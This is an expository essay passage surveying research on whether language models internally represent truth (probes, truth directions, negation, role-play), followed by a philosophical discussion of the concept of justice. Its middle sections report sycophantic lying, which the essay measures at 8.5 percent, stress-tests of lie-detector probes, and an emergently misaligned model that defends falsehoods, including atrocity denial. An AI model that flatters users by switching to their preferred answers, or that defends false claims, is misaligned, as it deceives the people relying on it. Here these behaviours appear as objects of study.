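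This check is weaker support than it seems. Its labels come from the collection presented in *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event only by the text. "Certain-false" therefore means that the event did not happen, according to the article. An accurate report that a bomb failed to explode and that nobody fled contains two certain-false events and no false statements. The check shows that denials cluster, which makes it only somewhat more likely that falsehoods do too.

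Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had earlier suggested that falsehoods might cluster because truthful sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they share, which lets a model work out which kind of source is writing. They tested this with invented arithmetic in which each symbol had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a label for its author. In one version, two authors used the right meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every symbol, and two others used it at most 20 percent of the time. In another, each author was reliable about different symbols. Linear probes predicted whether the model would answer correctly on new symbols more accurately in the first version, where the same authors were reliable for every symbol.

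The team also trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on truthful answers to some questions. Human judges then rated 58 percent of its answers to unrelated questions as truthful, up from 32 percent. Joshi and colleagues cautioned that the features a model uses to group truthful sources might be superficial. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models learn more from sources whose information fits later training examples.

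A model can do all this by recognising who is writing. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model would still separate true from false in texts with no author or style.

### A world of four-part texts

Each text in their toy world consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one right attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are right. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of attributes. The only clue to whether the second attribute will be right is whether the first one was.

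To see how much this clue helps, suppose that ρ is 0.9, there are 1,024 attributes, and the model has memorised the right attribute for every subject. Losses are in bits, so logarithms are to base 2.

A model that ignores the clue does best by giving the right second attribute a probability of about 0.9 and spreading the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole list. Its loss is about 0.15 bits when the right attribute comes next and about 13.3 bits when a wrong one does, for an average of 1.47 bits.

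A model that can distinguish truthful texts from random ones has no loss on truthful texts, because it gives the right attribute a probability of 1. On random texts, it gives all 1,024 attributes the same probability, so its loss is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Since one text in ten is random, its average loss is 1 bit, about 0.47 bits less than that of a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of text.

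The general derivation has the same steps. If the number of attributes A is very large, a random pick is almost never right, and the average losses are

without the hidden bit: ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ)[log₂ A + log₂(1/(1 − ρ))]

with the hidden bit: (1 − ρ) log₂ A

The terms containing A cancel, because neither model can guess which random attribute will come next. The difference is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

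which is called the binary entropy of ρ and measures how uncertain the hidden bit was in the first place. It is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, about 0.47 when ρ is 0.9 and about 0.08 when ρ is 0.99. A model therefore gains most from tracking truthfulness when true and random texts are equally common, and gains nothing when every text is true.

The hidden bit does not appear in the text, so the model has to infer it by comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorised for the first subject. The model must therefore learn the facts first.

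### Two phases of learning

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ at 0.99. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples. It then gave the right second attribute a probability close to 1 even in random texts, where this mistake greatly increased its loss. A linear probe could separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability when the text had started with a falsehood.

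So a gain of 0.08 bits was enough to produce the separation, though slowly. The separation took even longer to appear when 99.9 percent of the texts were true. When all the texts were true, it appeared in a simpler version with fixed attention but not in models that learned where to direct their attention.

The separation depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. During training, the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute come to nearly cancel. Suppose each state has only two numbers. The first is the sum of the two contributions, and the second is always 1. France contributes 3 and Paris −3, while Peru contributes −3 and Lima 3.

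| Text | State before normalisation | Length | State after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Peru, Lima | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| France, Lima | (6, 1) | 6.08 | (0.99, 0.16) |
| Peru, Paris | (−6, 1) | 6.08 | (−0.99, 0.16) |

Before normalisation, the true texts lie exactly between the two false ones, so no linear probe can put both false texts on one side and the true ones on the other. After normalisation, the second number alone separates them, since it is 1 for true texts and 0.16 for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version of this result for their simplified model. In the one-layer model that learned all its own weights, the probe did no better than guessing until after normalisation.

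Normalisation, which scales the state to a fixed length, also lets the model use the difference between true and false pairs. After a true pair, little is left over in the state, so the part that favours "British" for Churchill remains large and the prediction is confident. After a false pair, the leftovers make up much of the state, so scaling shrinks that part and the model spreads its probability over more attributes.

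### From the toy world to larger models

The same two phases appeared when the team trained small but more standard models on pairs of ordinary sentences that were either both true or both false. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment could not show whether a separation between true and false statements about workplaces would also apply to statements about birthplaces.

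Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, on sentences about which language someone speaks. The right answer was about 4.55 times as probable after true sentences as after two false ones. When they shifted the model's internal states in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones, the right answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis, though a model might also give worse answers after false sentences because it is imitating them.

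The team tracked learning in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with copies saved at different stages of training. After 1,000 steps, the model completed fewer than 1 percent of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true had an AUROC of 0.47, about what guessing gives. After 20,000 steps, the figures were 66 percent and 0.75, and by the end of training they were 88 percent and 0.83. Memorisation and the separation of true from false largely rose together, perhaps because ordinary training text keeps introducing new facts. The team found no evidence that normalisation caused the separation in Pythia, where the separation built up gradually over many layers. Training may therefore reward separating true from false in large models as it does in the toy model, but produce the separation in a different way.

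A more recent model shows a similar gradual improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training, and to 0.105 at the end of the second. This happened before the model was trained on ratings, so ratings cannot explain the improvement.

But most true statements also sound true, so a probe could improve by tracking either property. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave OLMo-3 a list of obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that had learned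 from the list to label claims by how true they sound would get these wrong.

During training, OLMo-3 switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true, while its scores on common tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and more general ways of computing an answer compete for the model's limited capacity. The labelled examples fit both rules, so a model that had learned to tell true from false could still answer wrongly by following what sounded true.

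### Frequent, consistent or true

The toy model learns to detect agreement with the attribute that most often follows a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and define truth in their toy world as the frequent attribute. The toy world contains no facts about France beyond the attribute their program assigns to it, so if the program had treated Rome as the right attribute, the same training would have put Rome on the true side and Paris on the false side.

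The result still refutes the claim that prediction could never produce such a distinction. It also counts against *Language Without Propositions*, which argues that models represent meaning only at the level of words. "France" and "Paris" both occur in true and in false texts, so neither word alone shows which kind of text it is in. The model has to represent whether the two are correctly paired, and this affects how confidently it predicts the next attribute. It learned to do this without being directly trained to, because doing so improved its predictions.

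A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the model is separating true from false. A model that tracked only which words usually appear together would classify "Einstein failed mathematics" as true if enough writers repeated it. This objection is close to Arai and Tsugawa's consensus proposal, with the writers of the training text in place of raters.

Falsehoods in the toy world are also unusually easy to detect because the program picks them at random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability that it divided between that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model with no preference would have given it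 50 percent. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the correct solution got about 49 percent, so the preference disappeared. In a related test, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, and in 90 percent of pairs when the rule supplied 80 percent.

A false rule that was consistent and as common as the truth did just as well, with one exception. When the false rule affected only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct solution kept a small advantage, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

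Claims that the moon landing was faked or that the Earth is flat are closer to a consistent false rule than to random errors, because believers tend to repeat the same ones. A model could predict them by recognising that community of believers, without representing falsehood in general. By contrast, when the toy model detects a falsehood, it only learns to be less confident in the right attribute and still cannot predict which false one will come next. Neither task requires a single internal state that marks both a conspiracy theory and a slip in arithmetic as false.

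The toy world leaves out the connections between facts, and these might let prediction teach a model about truth itself. The capital of France has no bearing on anyone's nationality there. In ordinary text, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third. A popular falsehood can therefore conflict with many less popular truths. The story about Einstein's schooling, for example, conflicts with the school's records and with accounts of what Einstein studied as a boy. A model might predict all these texts better if it detected the conflict, and it could then come to classify the popular story as false.

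The toy experiment cannot test this, because its facts have no logical connections. A test on a large model would need false statements that most writers present as true but that contradict facts most writers get right. If the model's internal states grouped these statements with other false ones, frequency alone could not explain how the model separates true from false.

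## Truth in the internal states of models

Researchers found directions that separate true statements from false ones about two years before Ravfogel and colleagues explained how training could produce them. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal states. Burns and colleagues used no labels. They searched for a direction that gave opposite readings for a statement and its negation, because the two can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark used the difference between the average states for true and false statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that this direction also worked for other topics and sentence structures.

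A probe with thousands of numbers might create such a pattern by itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned. Four kinds of probe trained on statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the original weights, all four reached 1.0, so the difference they detected between true and false statements came from the model's training.

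Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy requires correct readings only on subjects the model has had a good chance to learn. Readings get worse on other subjects. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a very small model on 45 pairs of common facts and falsehoods, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". A single direction had an AUROC of 0.938. The AUROC was 0.792 on 250 pairs from a collection with many obscure facts, and the model could complete only 32 percent of a sample of facts from that collection. These results meet the standard, but well-known facts are usually also familiar combinations of words, and the direction might track only that familiarity.

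### Sentences containing "not"

Negation helps to tell truth from association, because "Paris is not in Japan" is true even though Paris and Japan don't go together. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, trained on sentences without "not", failed on sentences with it. The probes therefore failed the second of the four standards, coherence, which requires that a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true also marks "Paris is not in France" as false.

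A toy model shows how a probe can get negated sentences exactly backwards. Suppose that each state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the city is in the country named and −2 if it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". We train a probe on the two affirmative sentences by subtracting the state for the false one from the state for the true one:

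(1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

The same subtraction for the negated sentences gives (1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (2, −4). Adding the two directions gives (4, 0).

| Sentence | True? | State | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 |

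Both numbers separate the true affirmative sentences from the false ones, so the training examples couldn't show which number the probe should rely on. The probe gives more weight to the second because its gap is larger. On the negated sentences, it scores the false one above the true one, for an AUROC of 0. The combined direction gives the second number no weight and classifies all four sentences correctly.

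Real models can behave much like this. In the small model that Vicidomini tested, a direction found from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction that combined the two kinds raised the AUROC on negated sentences to 0.954.

Bürger and colleagues had proposed this solution in 2024. In their account, the states vary along two directions. The first separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the second has a relation to truth that reverses when "not" is added. For simple facts like those about Paris, the second direction can't be distinguished from a record of which names belong together. The sceptic's suggestion that models track only word associations therefore describes the second direction well, but not the first, which groups "Paris is not in Japan" with the true sentences.

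How well a probe works on negated sentences depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Success required only an AUROC above 0.5, and the probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in its post-trained version. The probes also beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". These results don't fully test coherence, because an AUROC compares groups of sentences and doesn't measure whether each statement and its negation get opposite readings.

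The reading also changes from layer to layer. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on sentences of this kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they ranked negated sentences almost completely backwards. By the middle layers they ranked them correctly. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each explained about 33 percent, and after that the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

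This resembles the sentiment score at "Don't doubt it", which turned positive only after several layers. The model seems to represent the association between Paris and France first and process "not" in later layers. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would conclude that the model had no general representation of truth, while one who probed only layer 25 would miss the problem.

### Recalling an answer and working one out

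Most early studies used facts that a model could simply recall. Poulis and colleagues compared nine tasks that needed different amounts of work. Six were about cities. The easiest of these stated one fact. Others added "not", joined two facts with "and", or required counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are German. The other three tasks were arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations, up to (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Wrong answers were within 10 of the correct ones, so that they didn't look absurd.

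The probes were almost perfect on recalled facts from the early or middle layers on. For sums and longer counts, a usable direction appeared in later layers and worked less well. Counts over two cities behaved like recalled facts, presumably because the model could check each city without counting. A probe trained on two-city counts reached only 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counts. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

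One explanation is that the model has no general way of marking statements as true. Another is that it had not worked out the answers. It had to read each sum without writing anything down, and Poulis and colleagues did not test whether it could solve the sums. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an experiment that favours the second explanation. A model read about an ant moving around a grid, followed by a statement of where the ant ended up. A probe for whether the statement was right had an AUROC of 0.70 on short paths, but 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down. If a model can't do a sum, its failure to mark the answer as true or false is no more evidence against its having a concept of truth than a person's failure to judge the same sum would be.

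More informatively, probes trained on sums also worked on statements about cities. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums averaged 0.96 on three kinds of recalled fact about cities. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0, and even a probe trained on two-step sums reached 0.96. The equation 37 + 15 = 52 shares no words or subject matter with a sentence about Dortmund, so word associations can't explain this. But the direction depended surprisingly heavily on the prompt. For recalled facts, the direction found without the question was almost at right angles to the one found with it. Poulis and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their harder statements tended to be longer, which may account for some of the decline.

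### Five kinds of truth

The third standard, uniformity, asks for one method of reading a model's states that works across subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, put it to a broad test in Llama 3.3 70B, with five kinds of statement:

- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
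- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: a verdict on something a person did, such as "This is not wrong" about giving a jury correct information.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on, and it also worked well on the other four kinds.

The probes for the five kinds of truth, however, could barely detect sycophantic lying. To collect examples, the team asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a user who claimed relevant expertise and named a preferred answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5 percent of the time. When the team compared these cases with matched ones in which the model kept its original answer, the probes told them apart with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

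These answers may not have been lies. A model that changes its answer because a professor of physics disagrees could be deferring to an expert, and then a truth probe would have nothing to detect. But a probe trained on these examples did separate them, so the model's states differed between the two cases in some way that the ordinary truth probes missed. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary probes did better in base models, with an AUROC on sycophantic answers of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models and 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. They suggest that this change might help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, though it could also be a side effect of whatever makes them more sycophantic.

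The probes also scored about 0.55 on a second test, in which the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies in this test, because such statements went against the user's request. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. The actual score fits neither, so the instruction to pretend must have disturbed the probes' readings.

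A probe trained on all the data, including both kinds of lying, worked well on all of it. The team therefore argues that a model has some truth directions that apply to all the statements tested, some that apply to a few kinds and some that apply to only one. When they removed the most general directions from the states, they could still find others that worked for one kind of statement and did little better than chance on the rest.

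This only partly meets the standard of uniformity. One direction can work for every kind of statement, but researchers found it only by fitting it to every kind. They therefore couldn't rely on it to read a model's beliefs about unsettled questions of a kind it had never been fitted to.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) identified the directions that separated right from wrong answers in five models, using three sets of multiple-choice questions: school science, school biology and questions that invite common misconceptions. In most of the models, the directions for the three sets were nearly at right angles to each other, and the team concluded that models have several independent notions of correctness rather than a single one.

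The angle between two directions can be misleading, however. Suppose a model's states vary in their first number but always have the same second number. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) then point almost opposite ways, with a similarity of −0.92, yet rank every state in the same order. Ying and colleagues found that something like this happens in real models, whose states have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary measure of similarity explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes carried over from one kind of statement to another, while a measure that discounted directions along which the states hardly vary explained 98 percent.

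Armstrong and colleagues' transfer tests are more useful here than the angles they report. In three small models, the direction derived from school science also helped choose the right answers in biology and world history. But it was 11 to 27 percentage points worse than the model's own probabilities at choosing the most natural ending for a sentence. A direction that tracked only how plausible a text sounds should have done well on that task.

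### Correct verdicts and approved ones

The direction that transfers from facts about triangles to ethical statements more likely tracks whether a verdict is correct than whether the conduct was good. The ethical statements are verdicts, and a correct verdict can be a condemnation, so they don't test whether models treat good conduct as a form of truth. If someone lied to the jury, the true statement is "This is wrong," and a direction that tracked approval of the conduct would give that statement a low score. We would expect a direction that tracks correct verdicts from the ordinary concept of truth, since Tarski's rule applies to "Lying to a jury is wrong" just as it does to "Snow is white".

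It is still unclear what makes a verdict "right" for the model. People generally agree about the conduct described in the ethical statements, so the correct verdict is also the popular one and the one a well-behaved assistant would give. The fictional statement about Frodo carrying the ring belongs with the truths because it matches the book, even though Frodo never existed. The true statements of all five kinds may share only correctness by whichever standard applies, whether that is a map, a definition, a novel or common morality. People also call all these statements true, but they can explain the difference if someone asks whether Frodo was a real person.

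More worryingly, some probes may detect whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking a model for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The researchers then compared the right number in round brackets with a wrong number in square ones. Nearly all the probes from earlier work gave the wrong number the higher truth score. Some also tracked how likely an answer was instead of whether it was true.

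Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. This probe ranked the right number first and did well on their other tests. The model's states therefore contain something closer to truth than to obedience, although a probe may miss it if the two coincide in its training examples. An equivalent test for ethics would need verdicts that are right but unpopular, and people would disagree about which ones those were.

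### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that sorts every statement into true or false must give nonsense one of those labels too. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. Ordinary probes often gave such sentences a confident label. They also labelled fragments such as "The city of", which can't yet be true or false. This supports part of the criticism in *Language Without Propositions*, since a probe that labels a fragment true can't be detecting the truth of a whole statement.

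Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad replaced the two-way probe with three separate ones, for true, false and neither, and combined their scores into probabilities. Their method identifies the most informative tokens instead of relying on the last one. They assumed that a model's judgment of truth appears only once the sentence has made its claim, which in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" happens at "Latvia". Across 16 openly available models, they found that the signals for truth and falsehood were not symmetrical, and that a third signal was distinct from both.

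The third signal may have more to do with knowledge than with truth. By their definition, a statement counts as neither if what the model has learned gives too little support to both the statement and its negation. A true sentence about a real village that the model had never read about would therefore count as neither, like a statement about Staakess. The three probes may correspond to accepting a statement, rejecting it and having no opinion. Having no opinion on some statements is part of handling truth well, but someone with the concept also understands that a statement can be true when nobody has an opinion on it, like the one about the number of leaves on an oak.

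### Steering along truth directions

The last of the four standards is use, and the evidence for it is the weakest. In earlier work, Kenneth Li and others had steered models into giving more truthful answers. Ying and colleagues asked which directions have this effect. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in

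log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the right answer about 5 percent more probable relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which makes the right answer about 7 percent less probable relative to the wrong one. The specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured and seldom corrected its mistakes.

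Steering along the direction that best satisfied uniformity gave slightly worse results than not steering. The team offers two explanations. One is that the questions were purely factual, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction did even more harm. The other is that only the probe uses the general direction. If a model has one direction for geography and another for arithmetic, a probe can add them together and separate true from false statements on both subjects, even if no part of the model uses the sum. In that case, "the model's representation of truth" would be a collection of narrower ones.

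These effects are small, which limits what either explanation can establish. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, which is a much larger change than a 5 percent shift in the odds between two names.

### Models in character

Role-play offers another way to study use, because a model in character says false things on purpose. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures. Some of the false claims were ones the character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The team scaled the truth scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

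They induced the characters by several methods. In the simplest form of training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions answered in character. The model took on the identity in 98.4 percent of tests, but the character's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale. The team also made the model assert one of these false beliefs and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the claim 14.2 percent of the time, and often withdrew it while staying in character. It defended true claims from the same era 64.9 percent of the time, which suggests it wasn't simply giving in to pressure.

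Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with a more intensive method of character training and with emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, which in this study were bad medical advice.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
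| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Intensive character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two concern beliefs from the character's era. The shift of 0.28 concerns claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while the 56 percent comes from 390 false claims in 13 categories, some of them neutral. The misaligned model defended these false claims more often than true statements (56 versus 35 percent).

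The fine-tuned model thus behaves rather like an actor, who can say a false line convincingly without believing it. This is evidence that its internal states separate what is true from what it is saying. The truth scores also had some connection with behaviour. Among the fine-tuned models, the chance that a model would defend a claim rose from about 7 percent for claims with low scores to about 27 percent for claims with high ones. But the intensively trained model defended more falsehoods than the misaligned one, even though its scores had shifted less than half as much, so the score can't be the only thing that determines whether a model defends a claim.

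Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and that outdated beliefs differ from the plain facts on which they trained the probes. Their scores for outdated beliefs add to this doubt. These beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale after persona fine-tuning, which implies a score of about 0.38 beforehand, but a probe that measured only truth should have put them close to 0. The model may be unsure about some of these claims, or the probe may respond to how respectable a falsehood sounds. Modern experts also reject all of these beliefs, so an internal state that tracked current expert opinion instead of truth would give similar results.

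Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements in this experiment appeared as the user's words, which leaves open whether the model would have said them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues had already tried putting the statements in the model's own turn, which made little difference, but the model still hadn't composed them. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used answers that models wrote themselves while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and citizens of fictional worlds. Many existing lie detectors failed to separate true answers from false ones when both appeared under the same character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues' retrained probe still separated them, which supports the idea that the model's states continue to represent what the ordinary assistant takes to be true while the model plays someone else.

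### What the states add to the answers

Many of these studies encouraged the idea that a model's internal states can contain correct answers that its output doesn't give. Armstrong and colleagues used 50 example questions to find a direction in those states for correct answers, then scored new answers along it. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 28.7 percent of the time by its own probabilities and 80.4 percent of the time by this score. But when the model composed its own answers, choosing among five of them by the score was slightly worse than taking the model's first choice. Armstrong and colleagues blame a mismatch in format, since the answers in their examples were short and tidy while the model's own answers varied in length and wording.

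Several recent results suggest that internal states add little to what the text already shows. A probe may succeed because wrong answers are worded differently from right ones, a difference visible in the text itself. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes on answers that models wrote freely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by about 3 percentage points or less, compared with features of the question alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to information from the output raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in another. On the other task, where the output already gave nearly perfect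 predictions, the gain was less than 0.005.

There are exceptions. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from models' internal states, with a method fitted to only a few dozen known values. These estimates were often more accurate than the figures the models stated, especially for less common statistics. On the short ant paths, where the wording couldn't reveal the answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers.

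A model doesn't need hidden knowledge to have a concept of truth. If it always used its representation of truth when it answered, we would learn nothing more from a probe than from the answer. The small gains from probing are therefore compatible with a model that represents truth and uses it well. They are equally compatible with a model that has no such representation and whose mistakes are predictable from the question, since correctness, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* puts it, is a relation between output and world "that the model need not represent". Ordinary questions can't distinguish between these possibilities. Role-play is more informative because the model's words then conflict with its usual view of the facts, so a probe whose output still matches the facts can't be relying on what the character says.

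## What justice is and how models judge it

Aristotle held that justice treats like cases alike, and Roman lawyers later defined it as the steady will to give people their due. Partly like Tarski's rule for "true", these formulas limit which judgments about justice a person can consistently hold. Someone who thinks a fruit picker is due a day's wages must think it unjust to withhold them, and must think the same about any other picker who did the same work. But Tarski's rule gives the exact condition under which "snow is white" is true, while neither formula specifies what anyone is due or which similarities between people count. A landowner who treated all slaves alike, and believed that slaves were due nothing, would have followed both formulas and still been gravely wrong about justice.

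### Kindness, harm, law, equality and approval

What is just is often also kind, harmless, legal, equal and popular. To tell whether a model tracks justice, researchers therefore need cases in which justice and these other qualities do not occur together.

A teacher who passes one failing student because the student has had a hard year is being kind, but the others who failed with the same mark can fairly complain. Kindness can also give people more than they are due. A lender who forgives a debt is generous, since collecting it would usually not be unjust.

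In 1957, the philosopher H. J. McCloskey put a case to utilitarians in which preventing harm conflicts with justice. A sheriff can stop a riot that will kill several people only by framing an innocent man and having him hanged. One death is less harm than several, but the man has done nothing to deserve it. Some philosophers think the sheriff should frame him anyway. They usually mean that preventing harm matters more than justice here, not that the hanging is just.

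The law and public opinion can also be wrong about what is just. In 1850 the US Congress required citizens to help return escaped slaves to their owners, so people who hid escaped slaves broke the law but did nothing unjust. When a French military court convicted Alfred Dreyfus of treason in 1894, much of the public approved, but he was innocent.

Equality is harder to separate from justice, because many people think justice is a kind of equality. Suppose a farmer pays two pickers the same for the day, though one worked eight hours and the other four. The first picker will probably say that the equal pay is unfair. The farmer could reply that both have families to feed. Reasonable people can disagree about this case, unlike the Dreyfus case, so a model could hesitate over it and still have the concept of justice.

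### One concept and its rival conceptions

John Rawls explained such disputes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People who share the concept agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Their conceptions differ over which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

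Suppose the farmer has £120 to divide between one picker who filled twice as many baskets and another who has three children to support. Someone who thinks justice means rewarding work might give the first £80 and the second £40, someone who thinks it means meeting need might reverse the figures, and an egalitarian would give them £60 each. All three would object if the farmer paid the first picker more for being a friend's daughter. Although they disagree about what justice requires, they agree that unequal shares have to be justified by a relevant difference between the pickers.

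W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes of this kind may never end, even if nobody is at fault. He called their subjects essentially contested concepts, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept stands for something valuable that has several parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie compared the sides to supporters of rival teams in a sport where nobody keeps score and the title goes to whichever team plays best.

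A critic can ask why justice is one contested concept instead of several concepts with the same name. Gallie answered that all sides trace their use of the word back to a shared example, whose achievement they are trying to continue. His answer works better for art than for justice, since there was no original just society for everyone to imitate.

If Gallie is right, a thinker with a full grasp of justice should be able to pick one of the three divisions of the £120 and also understand that the other two are rival answers to the same question.

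### Moral Twin Earth

A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons offers another reason to think that people with different standards can share a concept. It adapts an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, in which a distant planet is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Most philosophers conclude that the word "water" there means something different from ours. If we say that XYZ isn't water and the locals say that it is, we are not contradicting each other.

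In the early 1990s, some philosophers held that moral words such as "right" refer to whatever property regulates people's use of them, just as "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O regulates our use of that word. Horgan and Timmons asked them to imagine two communities. On Earth, what people call "right" depends on which act has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, and what they call "right" depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. Both communities use the word to decide what to do and whom to praise or blame.

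Suppose both communities discuss McCloskey's sheriff. The Earthlings say that framing the man is right, and the Twin Earthlings say it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", both claims could be true and the two groups would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result, because the groups do disagree about what the sheriff should do. They conclude that the word's meaning does not come from the property that regulates its use. Both communities use the word in the same way when they decide what to do and criticise what people do.

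The philosopher Janice Dowell objects that this relies on our intuitions about words in a language nobody speaks, and that being good at English gives us no special insight into what those words mean. The objection has less force for real communities, which translate each other's moral words and argue with each other in translation.

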